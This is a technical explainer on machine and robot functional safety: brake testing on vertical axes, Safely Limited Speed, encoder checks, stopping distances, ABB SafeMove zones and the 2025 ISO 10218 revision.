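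A SIL 3 rating for SBC applies to the electrical command, not to the brake's springs or friction lining. DGUV warns that wear or oil can reduce a brake's torque below its nominal value. A worn brake may therefore let the load slip even if the command to close is reliable. Bosch Rexroth, a German drive manufacturer, states in a drive manual that the motor's standard holding brake is not sufficient to guarantee personal safety. Pilz's *safe brake functions* (2012) likewise says that controlling a holding brake safely is often not enough for a vertical axis.

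The gap exists partly because the scope of ISO 13849-1 ends at the device that switches the power, such as a contactor or valve, and excludes the motor or brake. That makes sense if a failed motor merely stops. For vertical axes, the German accident insurers' institute and expert committee decided to count the brake as part of the safety function, although in 2014 Apfeld and colleagues described the question as not yet settled.

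### Testing the brake

In a static brake test, the motor pushes against the closed brake while the control checks that the axis does not move. DGUV recommends a test torque of 1.3 times the load torque, and Apfeld and colleagues recommend 1.5 times the maximum. With the full load in place, gravity already supplies the load torque, so the motor only has to push downward with the remaining 0.3 or 0.5 times that torque.

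A static brake test can drop the load if the brake is faulty. SEW-Eurodrive's *Functional description of the static brake test* therefore requires that nobody be in the danger zone and that the builder of a hoist allow for a falling load in the design, for example with buffers.

DGUV calls for an automatic brake test at least every eight hours or once a shift. If a locked guard keeps people out, the control can instead run the test just before it unlocks the guard. When a brake fails the test, the axis should move to a safe position if it still can, and the control should signal that the brake needs repair. The control must then force another test and block further operation until the brake passes. At commissioning, the builder has to simulate a failed brake to check that the control reacts correctly.

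This schedule is much less demanding than the usual rule for Category 2, which calls for 100 tests for every time the safety function has to act. If an operator reached under the axis every five minutes, and each visit counted as one demand, the machine would have to test its brake every three seconds. DGUV considers this unnecessary because of the accident history of vertical axes, but it describes no accidents and gives no figures. It also acknowledges that, under this exception, builders can't use the standard's simplified method to calculate a performance level for these brakes. The case for one test per shift therefore rests on experience that outsiders can't check, although the brake's design offers some support. The brake has several springs, so engineers don't generally expect it to fail completely and without warning, and a regular test may detect a gradual decline.

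A brake that holds a stationary load may take too long to stop a moving one, for instance because its lining has hardened. Apfeld and colleagues recommend a dynamic test at least once a year. The control removes the motor's torque while the axis is moving at a known speed with a known load, closes the brake, and measures how far the axis travels and how long it takes to stop. If either result exceeds its limit, the machine must not run again until someone has corrected the fault.

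### Protection according to where people stand

A brake test is enough for only some tasks. DGUV bases its recommendations mainly on how much of a person's body is under the axis and for how long.

| Situation | Recommended protection against a fall |
|---|---|
| The axis waits in a protected position while the operator works | Locked guards; an ordinary holding brake is enough |
| Only the operator's arms reach under the axis, for a short time | A holding brake with automatic tests |
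| People have to stand under the axis to load or assemble parts | Redundant means of holding the load, at Category 3 and PL c |
| People stand under the axis briefly during setup | Setup measures such as reduced speed, and a holding brake with automatic tests; redundant means if they stay longer |
| Maintenance, repair or cleaning | A prop, the lowest position or a mechanical lock, with the mains switch off and locked |

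If people have to stand under the axis, the builder can supplement the first brake with a second brake, a clamping device or a mechanical counterweight. The drive can also serve as the second means of holding the load, but DGUV then requires additional protection against power failure, because without power only the first brake would hold the load.

Maintenance requires stronger measures, and DGUV does not accept an ordinary pair of brakes for it. The hardware and software of older machines often can't accommodate new tests. If technical measures can't reduce the risk enough, the employer has to keep people out from under the axis, prop it up, or schedule inspections for wear.

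### Why standards combine two kinds of stop

A controlled stop is usually gentler. DGUV prefers it for routine and emergency stops wherever the risk assessment allows, because stopping with the mechanical brake wears the brake out. Apfeld and colleagues report that the insurers' test requirements for emergency brakes that also hold loads call for a million operations under a static load but only 2,000 under a dynamic one. A machine that used its brake to stop a moving load once a day would reach 2,000 operations in about five and a half years.

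A controlled stop also needs a working processor, inverter and power supply, and a fault in any of these may be the reason for the stop. STO with a spring-operated brake needs none of them. SS1 combines a controlled stop with STO. Since an emergency stop has to end with the power removed, every vertical axis that could fall on someone needs a mechanical way to hold its load.

Drives & Controls' *Safe braking stops vertical axes from dropping* describes a Rexroth system in which two brakes stop the axis if the drive fails to do so. The system controls and monitors the brakes separately from the drive.

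The second stage may need more distance than the first, so the builder has to decide whether people would be safe during the longer stop. Apfeld and colleagues consider a failure of the drive's braking unacceptable on calenders, which press sheet material between heavy rollers, because people may work close to where the rollers could pull them in. Depending on the performance level required, the builder may have to add a mechanical brake or a separate circuit that brakes the motor with direct current.

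## Safely Limited Speed on a machine opened for setting up

Some jobs require an axis to move while a worker stands beside it with the guard open. A machinist setting up a lathe may have to bring the tool up to the workpiece by eye. In an example from Siemens' drive manual *Safety Integrated* (2016), an operator enters a machine and moves a conveyor slowly with a button. A stop function alone is no use for these jobs because the worker needs the axis to move. The machine therefore combines Safely Limited Speed (SLS), which stops the axis if it moves too fast, with a switch that the worker must hold while the axis moves.

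### From automatic mode to setup mode

The worker first turns a selector switch from automatic to setup mode. Werner and colleagues list the European Machinery Directive's requirements for this mode. Automatic operation must be impossible. The axis may move only while the worker operates a control, and only under conditions that reduce the risk, such as limited speed, limited force or short steps. The machine's sensors must not trigger a hazardous movement. In automatic mode, a sensor that detects a workpiece may start the next production step, and a worker's hand could trigger the same sensor when the guard is open.

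The axis may still be moving fast when the worker turns the selector, so the drive has to slow it down first. Safe Speed Monitoring can keep the guard locked until the speed has fallen far enough.

The worker then opens the guard, holds an enabling switch and presses a button to move the axis. The enabling switch permits motion but can't start it. The three-stage type allows motion only in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing it all the way stops the axis, because a frightened person may do either. Squeezing a two-stage switch harder doesn't stop the axis, so this type needs an emergency stop button close by.

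SLS and the hand-held control that the worker holds down reduce the risk from the same movement, and designers can take one into account when they set the PL required of the other. In an example from Werner and colleagues, SLS has to reach PL d. The hand-held control then needs only PL c, because the worker has a better chance of dodging a slow axis. Designers can't lower both requirements this way, because each reduction would assume that the other function works.

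Holding an enabling switch for a long time is tiring. In an information sheet on watching machine tools at work, DGUV accepts that this can make the switch impractical, and that letting go mid-cut can seriously damage the workpiece or the machine. Both problems give workers a reason to bypass the switch, and Werner and colleagues tell machine builders to choose and place it so that it is difficult to bypass.

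Some robots also have a manual mode for testing programs at higher speeds. According to DGUV's *Industrial robots*, the high speed lapses if the enabling switch goes unpressed for more than five minutes, and the operator has to select it again. The five-minute timer is not a safety function.

### Why the safety part stops the axis instead of slowing it

In setup mode the ordinary control normally keeps the axis slow, and the safety part only checks the speed. *Safety functions*, from the manual for an ABB safety module, describes two limits. The drive keeps the motor at or below the lower one. If the motor exceeds the higher one, the trip limit, the safety module cuts torque to the motor, which coasts to a stop. SEW-EURODRIVE's *SLS safety sub-function with MOVISAFE® CS..A* describes a drive with an option that keeps its speed a set amount below the monitored limit. With the option off, the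 commanding software has to keep the speed below that limit.

When an axis is slightly too fast, Safe Torque Off (STO) is a more reliable response than bringing the speed back under the limit, because a correction would have to pass through the drive's only motor control and STO doesn't depend on it. If the motor control caused the excess speed, it may also fail to carry out the correction. A safety part that could correct the speed by itself would need its own motor control, and the manufacturer would have to develop all of that software to a functional safety standard. Correcting the speed would also leave the machine running with an unexplained fault.

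Manufacturers differ on which stop should follow. SEW-EURODRIVE's *SLS* describes Safe Stop 1 (SS1) as the usual reaction, and Pilz's *Safely reduced speed (SLS)* recommends it. Lenze's *Safely limited speed* lets the machine builder choose STO, SS1 or Safe Stop 2.

Controlled braking is better if the software commanded too high a speed and the drive itself is working properly. But as on a vertical axis, the safety part often can't identify the cause of a fault, so Werner and colleagues expect most detected faults to end in STO and a coasting motor. SS1 with ramp monitoring is a reasonable compromise because it attempts braking first.

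### Two signals on a circle

SLS depends on a correct speed measurement. Most drives get it from an encoder, a sensor on the motor shaft. In a common type, a disc with fine lines turns in front of a light sensor, which produces two signals, the sine and cosine of an angle φ that changes by 360 degrees each time a line passes. The drive calculates speed from how quickly φ changes.

The two signals also allow a simple check, because for any angle

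sin²φ + cos²φ = 1

The signals are the coordinates of a point that moves around a circle with a radius of 1. Most electrical faults push the point off the circle. If a fault halves the sine signal, for example, the sum of the squared signals drops to 0.25 when the sine should be at its peak. If the sine signal disappears, the sum drops to zero within half a period, which is less than a tenth of a degree of shaft rotation for a disc with 2,048 lines.

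DGUV's *Do safe drive controls also require safe position encoders?* (2013) said this check finds at least 99 percent of dangerous non-mechanical encoder faults. The updated version, *Brauchen sichere Antriebssteuerungen auch sichere Positionsgeber?* (2017), is more cautious, pointing out that some encoders can swap the two signals, which leaves the sum at 1. A swap makes the shaft appear to turn backward at the correct speed. SLS would still work if it applied the same limit in both directions, but a limit on direction would not.

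Two processors that compare their results can still miss an encoder fault. In principle, one could calculate speed from the sine signal and the other from the cosine, but many drives use decoder chips that need both signals. A fault in either signal then gives both processors the same wrong speed, so the comparison doesn't detect it. For such designs at the higher grades, DGUV requires what it calls ideal fault detection, meaning that the drive must detect every possible encoder fault quickly enough to prevent danger. The designer has to show this by systematically analysing how each part can fail. Even then, the PFH calculation assumes 99 percent fault detection instead of 100.

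### When the encoder comes loose

The most awkward fault is the encoder's shaft coming loose from the motor's, because the disc stops while the motor keeps turning. The signals freeze at a valid point on the circle, so the sum stays at 1 and the drive measures a speed of zero. SLS then no longer limits the axis's speed.

A loose encoder used to be noticed quickly because the drive needed its signals to time the motor's magnetic field, and the machine malfunctioned without them. DGUV warns that modern motor control can run for a while without the encoder, so the machine may appear to work normally. The fault is also hard to notice at standstill, when unchanging signals are normal. *Fundamental safety instructions*, from a Siemens drive manual, warns that a suspended load could move in this situation without the drive detecting it.

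Designers have three main defenses:

- They can fit two encoders, mounted so that no single fault affects both. A comparison then exposes the one that has come loose.
- They can use one encoder whose shaft and mounting are so much stronger than necessary that engineers may rule out a break. Werner and colleagues say this is acceptable even at PL e.
- They can have the drive compare the measured motion with the motion it should be producing. DGUV considers this difficult in practice because it requires detailed knowledge of the drive and motor, and it doesn't work where outside forces such as gravity move the axis.

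The second option has the lowest hardware cost, but engineers leave faults ruled out this way out of the PFH, so the figure depends on the encoder being installed correctly. Lenze's *Safety characteristics of the IG 2048-5V-V2 encoder* gives a PFH of 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ and a diagnostic coverage of 93.4 percent. The PFH alone would be low enough for PL e, but Lenze rates the encoder PL d.

Some motors have no room for an encoder, and Eureka's *encoderless safety drive integrated safety without an encoder* mentions compact motors and very fast spindles as examples. The drive can instead estimate speed from electrical quantities it already measures. A turning motor generates a voltage that rises with its speed, and the rotor of an ordinary induction motor turns slightly slower than the field the drive creates. These estimates avoid the coupling problem, but they are poor near standstill, where the generated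 voltage almost vanishes. Werner and colleagues say drives without encoders can't perform all the safety functions.

### How far a runaway axis travels

Even with a perfect measurement, the axis has to exceed the limit before the safety part reacts. Suppose the limit is 250 mm/s, the usual maximum for a robot under manual control, and a fault makes the axis accelerate at a = 5 m/s². The safety part takes a time t to detect the violation and start the stop, and the axis then slows at a rate b. If v is the limit, then

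peak speed = v + a × t

distance = v × t + ½ × a × t² + (peak speed)² / (2 × b)

With a reaction time of 20 milliseconds, the speed peaks at 350 mm/s. The axis travels 6 millimeters before the stop begins and another 12 while braking at 5 m/s², so it comes to rest about 18 millimeters after exceeding the speed limit. The table gives the results for other reaction times and for an axis that coasts, slowed by friction at 0.5 m/s².

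| Reaction time | Peak speed | Distance with braking at 5 m/s² | Distance when coasting at 0.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 300 mm/s | 12 mm | 93 mm |
| 20 ms | 350 mm/s | 18 mm | 129 mm |
| 50 ms | 500 mm/s | 44 mm | 269 mm |
| 100 ms | 750 mm/s | 106 mm | 613 mm |

The braking column is optimistic because an axis that runs away when its motor control fails probably can't brake under that same control. The coasting column is more realistic for the fault that SLS is supposed to catch. A machine builder who can't accept 13 centimeters of travel needs a mechanical brake or more distance between the worker and the moving parts.

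Reaction time matters because the axis keeps accelerating until the stop begins. Pilz's *Servo converters with drive-integrated motion monitoring and safe pulse disabler for shutdown* (2012) gives a reaction time of less than 10 milliseconds for a servo drive with built-in monitoring once the axis exceeds a limit. Activating the safety function from a separate controller takes about 60 milliseconds, during which an axis moving at 1 meter per second travels 6 centimeters.

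The distances in the table also start from the point where the axis crosses the limit. An axis that runs away from standstill first travels 6 millimeters in the 50 milliseconds it takes to reach 250 mm/s. With a 20-millisecond reaction and full braking, it moves about 25 millimeters in total, which is enough to trap a finger that was 20 millimeters from a clamping point.

A lower speed limit greatly reduces how far the axis can move. DOLD's *Safe Limited Speed (SLS)* gives 2 meters per minute, or 33 mm/s, as an example of a setup limit for machine axes. With the same acceleration, reaction time and braking, the axis peaks at 133 mm/s, four times the limit, but moves less than 4 millimeters from standstill.

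### False trips and margins

SLS can also stop a machine that has no fault, often because the machine is still slowing down when supervision of the lower speed begins. *Solution for Reduced speed on ABB IRB1200 with IRC5 Compact controller*, a post on an ABB forum, describes a robot that works at up to 1,000 mm/s and has to slow down to 250 mm/s when it receives a signal. The robot's program slows the arm, but that program isn't safety-rated, so the engineer also wanted SafeMove, ABB's safety option for robots, to supervise the 250 mm/s limit. When the same signal also switched on the supervision, SafeMove stopped the arm because it was still moving too fast. At 5 m/s², the arm would need 150 milliseconds to slow down.

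The usual solution is to delay monitoring slightly. In Kollmorgen's *SLS (Safely Limited Speed)*, monitoring can begin after a set time or when a calculated braking ramp reaches the limit, whichever comes first. It begins earlier if the axis is already slow enough.

A delay before the speed limit takes effect can leave the motor unmonitored while it should be slowing down, as in the timed version of SS1. Schneider Electric's *SLS1 to SLS4* describes an option to monitor the slowdown. Without this monitoring, SS1 can begin only when the delay ends. If the delay is half a second and a fault makes an axis accelerate from 1 meter per second at 5 m/s², the axis reaches 3.5 meters per second before the safety part reacts. The guard must therefore stay locked until the limit is in force.

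Other false trips come from setting the trip limit too close to the working speed. The actual speed varies under ordinary control, especially when the load changes, and the measurement fluctuates too. Suppose an encoder gives 8,192 counts per turn on a screw that advances 10 millimeters per turn. If the drive counts over 1 millisecond, an error of one count changes the measured speed by 1.2 mm/s. That is 0.5 percent of a 250 mm/s limit but almost 4 percent of a 33 mm/s limit. Counting over a longer time gives a steadier measurement, but the drive then takes longer to detect a runaway.

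The trip limit must thus be high enough to avoid false trips and low enough to allow for overshoot. If a risk assessment says that the axis must never exceed 250 mm/s, even during a fault, the machine builder has to subtract the overshoot from that figure. With an acceleration of 5 m/s² and a reaction time of 20 milliseconds, the overshoot is 100 mm/s, so the trip limit has to be 150 mm/s. The ordinary control might then hold the axis at about 130 mm/s. Much of the permitted speed goes unused, which is one reason a safety part that reacts faster is worth paying for.

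DOLD calls for an acceptance test after every change to a speed limit, in which the engineer drives the axis up to the limit and records the reaction. ABB's *Function test of reduced speed control* (2018) describes a simple field test for its robots. A technician programs a speed above 250 mm/s, runs the program in manual mode and times the robot over a known distance. A movement of 1 meter should take at least 4 seconds. This confirms the average speed but wouldn't reveal a brief overshoot.

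### Where 250 mm/s comes from

Werner and colleagues say that the acceptable speed differs from one machine to the next, and the standards for particular machine types set their own limits. The limit for industrial robots has changed little since the 1980s. A 1986 American standard set a maximum "slow speed" of 25 cm/s, and ISO proposed the same figure at about that time. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 makes reduced speed mandatory, with a maximum of 250 mm/s and a default grade of PL d or SIL 2. The European Union recognized this edition as a harmonized standard on September 7, 2026.

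Little research supports the number. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, called it "clearly arbitrary". Helander and Karwan (1987), in *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, wrote that members of the American standards committee and of the US group advising ISO had also recognized that it was arbitrary.

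Other organizations had chosen lower speeds. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, proposed 6 inches per second (15 cm/s), based on industry experience and foreign recommendations. A Japanese safety association recommended 14 cm/s, which Helander and colleagues believed was the only limit from an experiment on people.

In that 1984 experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues, participants pressed a button that should have raised a robot arm, but the arm moved toward them instead. They reacted in 0.53 seconds on average. The researchers added two standard deviations to allow for slow reactions, which gave 1.42 seconds. At 14 cm/s the arm moves just under 20 centimeters in that time, and the researchers assumed that a worker's face might be 20 to 30 centimeters away. At 25 cm/s the arm would move 36 centimeters and hit the face. The experiment therefore supports the Japanese limit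 better than the one that became the international standard, though it had only about a dozen participants, most of them male students.

Helander and colleagues ran a pilot experiment with nine men, who had to hit an emergency button whenever a robot arm moved past its expected stopping point.

| Arm speed | Average reaction time | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm/s | about 400 ms | 6 cm |
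| 25 cm/s | about 310 ms | about 7.5 cm |
| 45 cm/s | about 250 ms | 10.9 cm |

The men reacted faster when the arm moved faster, apparently because the error was easier to see, so raising the speed from 15 to 25 cm/s added only about 1.5 cm of overrun. The researchers considered this negligible. This result is the best experimental argument for 25 cm/s over 15 cm/s, but the men had practiced and were waiting for the arm to overrun. A worker concentrating on a weld would probably react later. The researchers found the results hard to interpret for safety and called for more work.

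Etherton (1987), in *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor*, was more favorable to 25 cm/s and suggested that people could recognize a hazard and react at that speed. He was concerned about a robot crushing a programmer against a fixed object. He divided the stopping time into the time a person needs to perceive the movement, decide and move a hand, and the time the robot needs to respond and brake. A safety component can shorten only the robot's part of this time. With a limit of 25 cm/s, SLS does not stop an arm moving toward a worker at 20 cm/s, so the worker has to release the enabling switch in time.

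Slowness can also make people careless. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment by Mitsuo Nagamachi in which participants stood as close to an approaching robot arm as they thought safe. The median distance was 19.5 cm when the arm moved at 46 cm/s, but only 1.3 cm at 14 cm/s. *Effects of Robot Arm Design and Movement Speed During Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) tested 56 people with a robot in virtual reality and found that their surprise and fear increased with its speed. But feelings are a poor guide to the risk of injury, since the 1.3 cm that Nagamachi's participants thought safe left them almost no time to react.

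The effect of the limit also depends on which part of the robot it applies to. The 1986 American standard covered every part of the robot, whereas DGUV's guide to industrial robots applies the 250 mm/s limit to the tool holder. If an arm swings around its base with the tool holder moving at 250 mm/s, 1 meter from the center, the tip of a tool that reaches half a meter farther moves at 375 mm/s.

### Limits on direction, acceleration, increment and torque

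The encoder signals that SLS uses can support several other limits. Safe Direction checks which way φ is changing. It can stop a machine part from moving toward the operator or keep a pair of rollers from reversing and pulling in a hand. The direction depends on both the sine and the cosine, so they can't serve as two independent channels for this function.

Printing machines use Safely Limited Increment to turn a roller a little at a time. The drive can count from zero after each start command, so it doesn't need the axis's absolute position, which a position limit would require.

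Safely Limited Acceleration monitors how quickly speed changes. Werner and colleagues give as examples grinding wheels that could burst if they sped up too quickly and open containers whose contents could spill. The function could in principle also catch a runaway earlier than SLS, because an axis starting from rest can reach an acceleration of 5 m/s² immediately but then needs 50 milliseconds to reach 250 mm/s. Noise makes this difficult, because with the encoder and screw described earlier, a one-count error between two 1-millisecond measurements looks like an acceleration of 1.2 m/s². Measuring over 10 milliseconds cuts this to about 0.01 m/s² but uses up some of the time gained.

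Safely Limited Torque needs a different measurement, usually the current in the motor windings, because an encoder doesn't measure how hard a motor is pushing. Its uses include powered doors and winding machines that could trap a worker. The motor's torque is only an indirect guide to the force on a person. On a screw that advances 10 millimeters per turn, a torque of 1 newton-meter pushes the slide with about 630 newtons if friction is ignored, roughly the weight of a 64-kilogram person.

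## Axis and space limits in industrial robot controllers

A speed limit doesn't restrict where a robot arm can go, so keeping the arm away from a fence or a loading table requires a position limit. On a single axis, the safety part of the controller only has to compare the measured position with the limit. An industrial robot often has six joints, and no single joint angle gives the tool's position, so the safety part must first calculate that position from the joint angles.

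### Position limits on a single axis

Suppose a slide travels 2 meters and has a loading door at one end. Safely Limited Position (SLP) can stop the slide if it enters the last 50 centimeters while the door is open. Safe Cam, which only switches an output signal, can instead keep the door locked until the slide is at the far end.

Both functions need the axis's absolute position. An encoder that only counts lines can't supply it after a power cut, so the machine first has to move the axis to a known reference point. Any error in that reference shifts the limit by the same amount.

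Like Safely Limited Speed, SLP acts only after the axis has crossed the limit. An axis moving at speed v, with reaction time t and braking rate b, overshoots by

s = v × t + v² / (2 × b)

With a reaction time of 20 ms and braking at 5 m/s², a robot overshoots the limit by 11 mm at 0.25 m/s, 120 mm at 1 m/s and 440 mm at 2 m/s. The machine builder has to set the limit at least that far in front of whatever it protects.

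### From motor angles to the position of the tool

ABB's SafeMove option applies such limits to a whole arm. FANUC and KUKA sell competing products called Dual Check Safety and SafeOperation. ABB's *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025) describes a safety controller inside the robot controller's main computer. It finds the arm's position roughly as follows:

1. A sensor on each motor gives the motor's angle within one turn, and a counter adds the completed turns.
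2. The safety controller divides the result by the gear ratio to get the joint angle.
3. It combines the joint angles with the dimensions of the arm and tool to get the positions of the elbow, wrist and tool.
4. It checks these positions, and simple shapes drawn around the upper arm and tool, against the permitted and forbidden spaces.

A flat arm with two joints shows the geometry. If the two sections have lengths L₁ and L₂, and the joints are at angles θ₁ and θ₂, the tip is at

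x = L₁ × cos θ₁ + L₂ × cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = L₁ × sin θ₁ + L₂ × sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

If a robot arm has two sections, 0.8 and 0.7 meters long, and the first is turned 30 degrees away from the direction of a fence and the second a further 30 degrees, the tip is 1.04 meters from the base, measured toward the fence. If the permitted space ends at 1.2 meters, the tip is 16 centimeters inside it.

SafeMove can also limit each joint's angle directly, which works like SLP with a choice of stops. If the integrator (the company that builds the robot into a production cell) selects a signal but no stop, the function works like Safe Cam. The signal drops to zero on a violation and stays there for at least 250 milliseconds, even if the joint returns to its range sooner.

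Joint limits alone waste a lot of space. In the two-joint example, the first joint would have to stay above 51 degrees to keep the tip behind the 1.2-meter line at every possible elbow angle. That rules out the position at 30 degrees, where the tip was well clear of the line. A limit on the tip's calculated position would allow it.

The more capable versions of SafeMove allow 16 zones, and the integrator can set each one to keep the robot inside or outside it. The integrator can enclose the tool in up to four shapes and the upper arm in up to two. A zone can also apply to the tool alone, but then the elbow may cross the boundary without triggering a stop.

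Space limits are not available for every robot. SafeMove does not support delta robots, whose several arms meet at one tool. For a robot hanging from a gantry, it offers only the functions that monitor individual axes.

### Comparing ordered and measured positions

A zone check is reliable only if the position it uses is accurate, so SafeMove compares each motor's ordered position with its measured position. The main computer calculates the ordered position and sends it to both the drive and the safety controller. The drive reports the measured position back. If the two positions differ by more than a permitted lag, the safety controller stops the robot.

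Two processors in the safety controller each make this comparison. ABB rates the result PL d with a Category 3 structure. It adds that protecting people who work under an axis without a counterbalance may require PL e, which SafeMove does not provide.

The ordinary main computer therefore supplies one of the two values, although the safety part exists partly to catch that computer's mistakes. The comparison and the zone check find different faults, so this is less of a weakness than it seems.

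| Fault | Ordered position | Measured position | What detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program orders a move through the fence | Outside the zone | Outside the zone | The zone check |
| A drive moves a joint without an order | Inside the zone | Departs from the ordered position | The comparison |
| A position sensor freezes during a move | Changes | Stays the same | The comparison |
| The tool is longer than its declared length | Inside the zone | Inside the zone | Neither, even if the real tip is outside |

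Outside forces can also push the arm off its commanded position, for example when it grinds a workpiece or changes a tool. To avoid false stops, the integrator can permit a larger lag within a chosen zone. This weakens every other SafeMove function there, because they all rely on comparing the commanded and actual positions. ABB therefore considers such a zone safe for machinery but not for people, who must stay out even if SafeMove is monitoring the robot's standstill.

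### Room to stop

A robot needs the same margin as a single axis. ABB's SafeMove starts braking only after the arm has left its permitted space, and ABB warns that the stopping distance depends on the robot type, load, position and speed.

The stop category also affects where the arm ends up. In a category 1 stop, the motors brake the arm along its programmed path. The safety controller monitors this and changes to a category 0 stop if the arm slows too gradually, or after one second in any case. In a category 0 stop, the mechanical brakes close and the arm leaves its path, so an integrator can't assume that an arm moving parallel to a fence will stay parallel to it.

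Slowing the robot near the fence reduces the margin needed between the edge of its zone and the fence. With the braking figures used earlier, a robot that works at 2 meters per second up to the edge needs a margin of 44 centimeters. If a safety function limits speed to 1 meter per second in the outermost 32 centimeters of the zone, a margin of 12 centimeters is enough. A robot that enters this strip at full speed triggers a stop immediately and comes to rest just short of the fence.

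ABB recommends that the integrator first cover the whole cell with a low speed limit, then add zones with higher limits and higher priority where the robot needs to work faster. Any area the integrator forgets keeps the low limit.

A safety function can also save money this way. ABB's *SafeMove* (2010), a data sheet for an earlier version, advertised smaller cells and fewer light curtains, barriers and mechanical position switches.

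Another piece of software, SafeMove Assistant, reads the safety limits and plans movements that stay within them, to avoid constant stops. By default it plans for 96 percent of the speed limit, and it stops the robot before the robot enters a forbidden zone. SafeMove Assistant is not a safety function, and it doesn't account for corrections made after planning, such as those that let the robot follow a conveyor. Violations are therefore more likely when such corrections are used.

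After a violation, the arm may be outside its permitted space, and it would be stuck there if the stop stayed in force. A worker can therefore switch to manual mode, hold the enabling switch and move the arm back at up to 250 mm/s.

### Tool data and calibration

The safety controller can't detect the tool, so it relies on the dimensions that the integrator entered. ABB stresses that the tool selected in SafeMove must match the one in the robot's program.

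Suppose a robot with a reach of 1.5 meters swings around its base at full stretch, and SafeMove limits the declared tool tip to 250 mm/s. If the real tool is half a meter longer than declared, its end moves at

250 × 2.0 / 1.5 = 333 mm/s

The safety controller still calculates 250 mm/s and does nothing. The error is larger if only the wrist turns. If the declared tip is 20 centimeters from the wrist joint and the real tip is 70 centimeters from it, the end of the tool can move at 875 mm/s.

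The position limit fails in the same way. In the two-joint example, an extra half meter puts the real tip at 1.29 meters, which is 9 centimeters outside the permitted space. The safety controller still calculates that the tip is 16 centimeters inside. A long workpiece in the gripper has the same effect if the declared shape doesn't include it.

Robots that change tools need a safe signal to select the data for the current tool. If the combination of signals becomes faulty, SafeMove keeps using the last tool selected. It could then use a shorter tool's dimensions after the robot has picked up a longer one.

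A moving base is another source of error. If a robot travels on a track at 250 mm/s while its arm moves the tool in the same direction at the same speed, the tool approaches a bystander ahead at 500 mm/s. SafeMove measures speed relative to the workshop for the tracks it supports. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 requires manufacturers to tell integrators how to apply limits to such extra axes, and calls the requirement a "head scratcher".

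The joint angles can be wrong too. An error of 1 degree at the base moves the tip of a 1.5-meter arm by 26 millimeters. With a gear ratio of 100 to 1, miscounting one motor turn causes an error of 3.6 degrees, or 94 millimeters at the tip.

SafeMove checks for such errors by synchronizing. The robot moves to a stored position, and the safety controller checks that the joint angles it calculates match the stored ones. If the integrator installs a physical switch that the robot activates at this position, each motor has to be within half a turn of its stored value. In this example, half a motor turn moves the tip 47 millimeters, so the check finds a miscounted turn but not a small calibration error. If a joint was moving when the power went off, SafeMove may need to synchronize again, and until it succeeds the robot can move only slowly in manual mode.

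### Protection of the settings

SafeMove restricts who can change its settings. Anyone may draft a configuration, but loading it into the safety controller and locking it each require a separate permission. ABB recommends that ordinary operators have neither.

When a technician loads a configuration, the software produces a report with a checksum of the settings. The technician prints and signs the report, restarts the controller, tests the safety functions, marks the configuration as validated and locks it. If someone later changes a setting, the checksum no longer matches the one on the signed report. An integrator can also protect groups of settings, each with its own checksum, from changes by customers.

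Passwords and checksums help to show that nobody has changed the settings since the test, but not that the settings were right. In *Activating Safemove Safe Zone*, a post on an ABB forum, a user describes defining the robot, tool and zones, synchronizing the axes, and validating and locking the configuration. The robot then left its zone without stopping. The user had drawn the zone but had not attached a supervision function to it, so the safety controller did not enforce it.

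The user found the mistake by driving the robot out of the zone, and an acceptance test should do the same at every limit. SafeMove Assistant has to be off during this test, or it may stop the robot before the safety function does. The test should also cover the worst combination of speed and load, because a robot that stops within the margin when slow and empty may overrun it when fast and loaded. ABB requires a separate check of each installed robot, because a mechanical deviation in one arm could make its calculated positions wrong.

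Some settings deliberately disable protection. In commissioning mode, a technician can make selected safety signals read as normal so that they don't trigger stops. Another setting excludes a robot from the safety configuration, so the robot behaves as if it had no safety module. As an extra precaution, a separate safety controller can block automatic operation whenever the configuration is unlocked.

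If SafeMove loses contact with external safety equipment, the robot does not stop automatically. The signals from that equipment drop to zero, and the integrator has to configure a function that stops the robot when this happens. By contrast, a drive with a PROFIsafe watchdog activates Safe Torque Off by itself when it loses its connection.

### The 2025 revision of ISO 10218

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 made the requirements for these functions much more detailed. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) describes it as the first major revision since 2011, after nearly eight years of work.

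Part 1 of the standard (ISO, 2025) covers the robot as the manufacturer supplies it, which counts as partly completed machinery. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the application, which also includes the tool, workpieces, program and surrounding equipment. The robot alone doesn't determine the danger, because a small load may be a hot metal bolt and a large one may be a box of paper tissues (ISO, 2025, Part 2, Introduction).

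The 2011 edition generally required PL d and Category 3 for all safety functions, whatever the robot's size. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compare the two editions and describe how Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has to meet three conditions:

- The manipulator (the arm itself) has a mass of at most 10 kilograms.
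- It can exert a force of at most 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kilograms.
- It moves at no more than 250 mm/s.

All other robots are in Class II. Safety functions in Class II robots need PL d or SIL 2, while those in Class I robots need only PL b or SIL 1. The maximum allowed rate of dangerous failures per hour is ten times as high for PL b as for PL d.

The low kinetic energy supports a lower requirement. Even if all 10 kilograms moved at 250 mm/s, the energy would be only 0.3 joules, about that of a 1-kilogram bag of sugar dropped 3 centimeters. A weak robot can still injure someone if it holds a blade, but Part 2 covers that hazard. IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of industrial robots to be in Class II.

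Part 2 replaces the single requirement with a list that gives each safety function a default level. For example, a protective stop, which a guard or light curtain triggers, needs PL d or SIL 2, but an emergency stop needs only PL c or SIL 1. Designers may choose another level if they carry out and document a more comprehensive risk assessment. IBF Solutions calls the list informative, meaning it only gives guidance, but ISO's table of contents marks the annex on safety function performance as normative, or binding.

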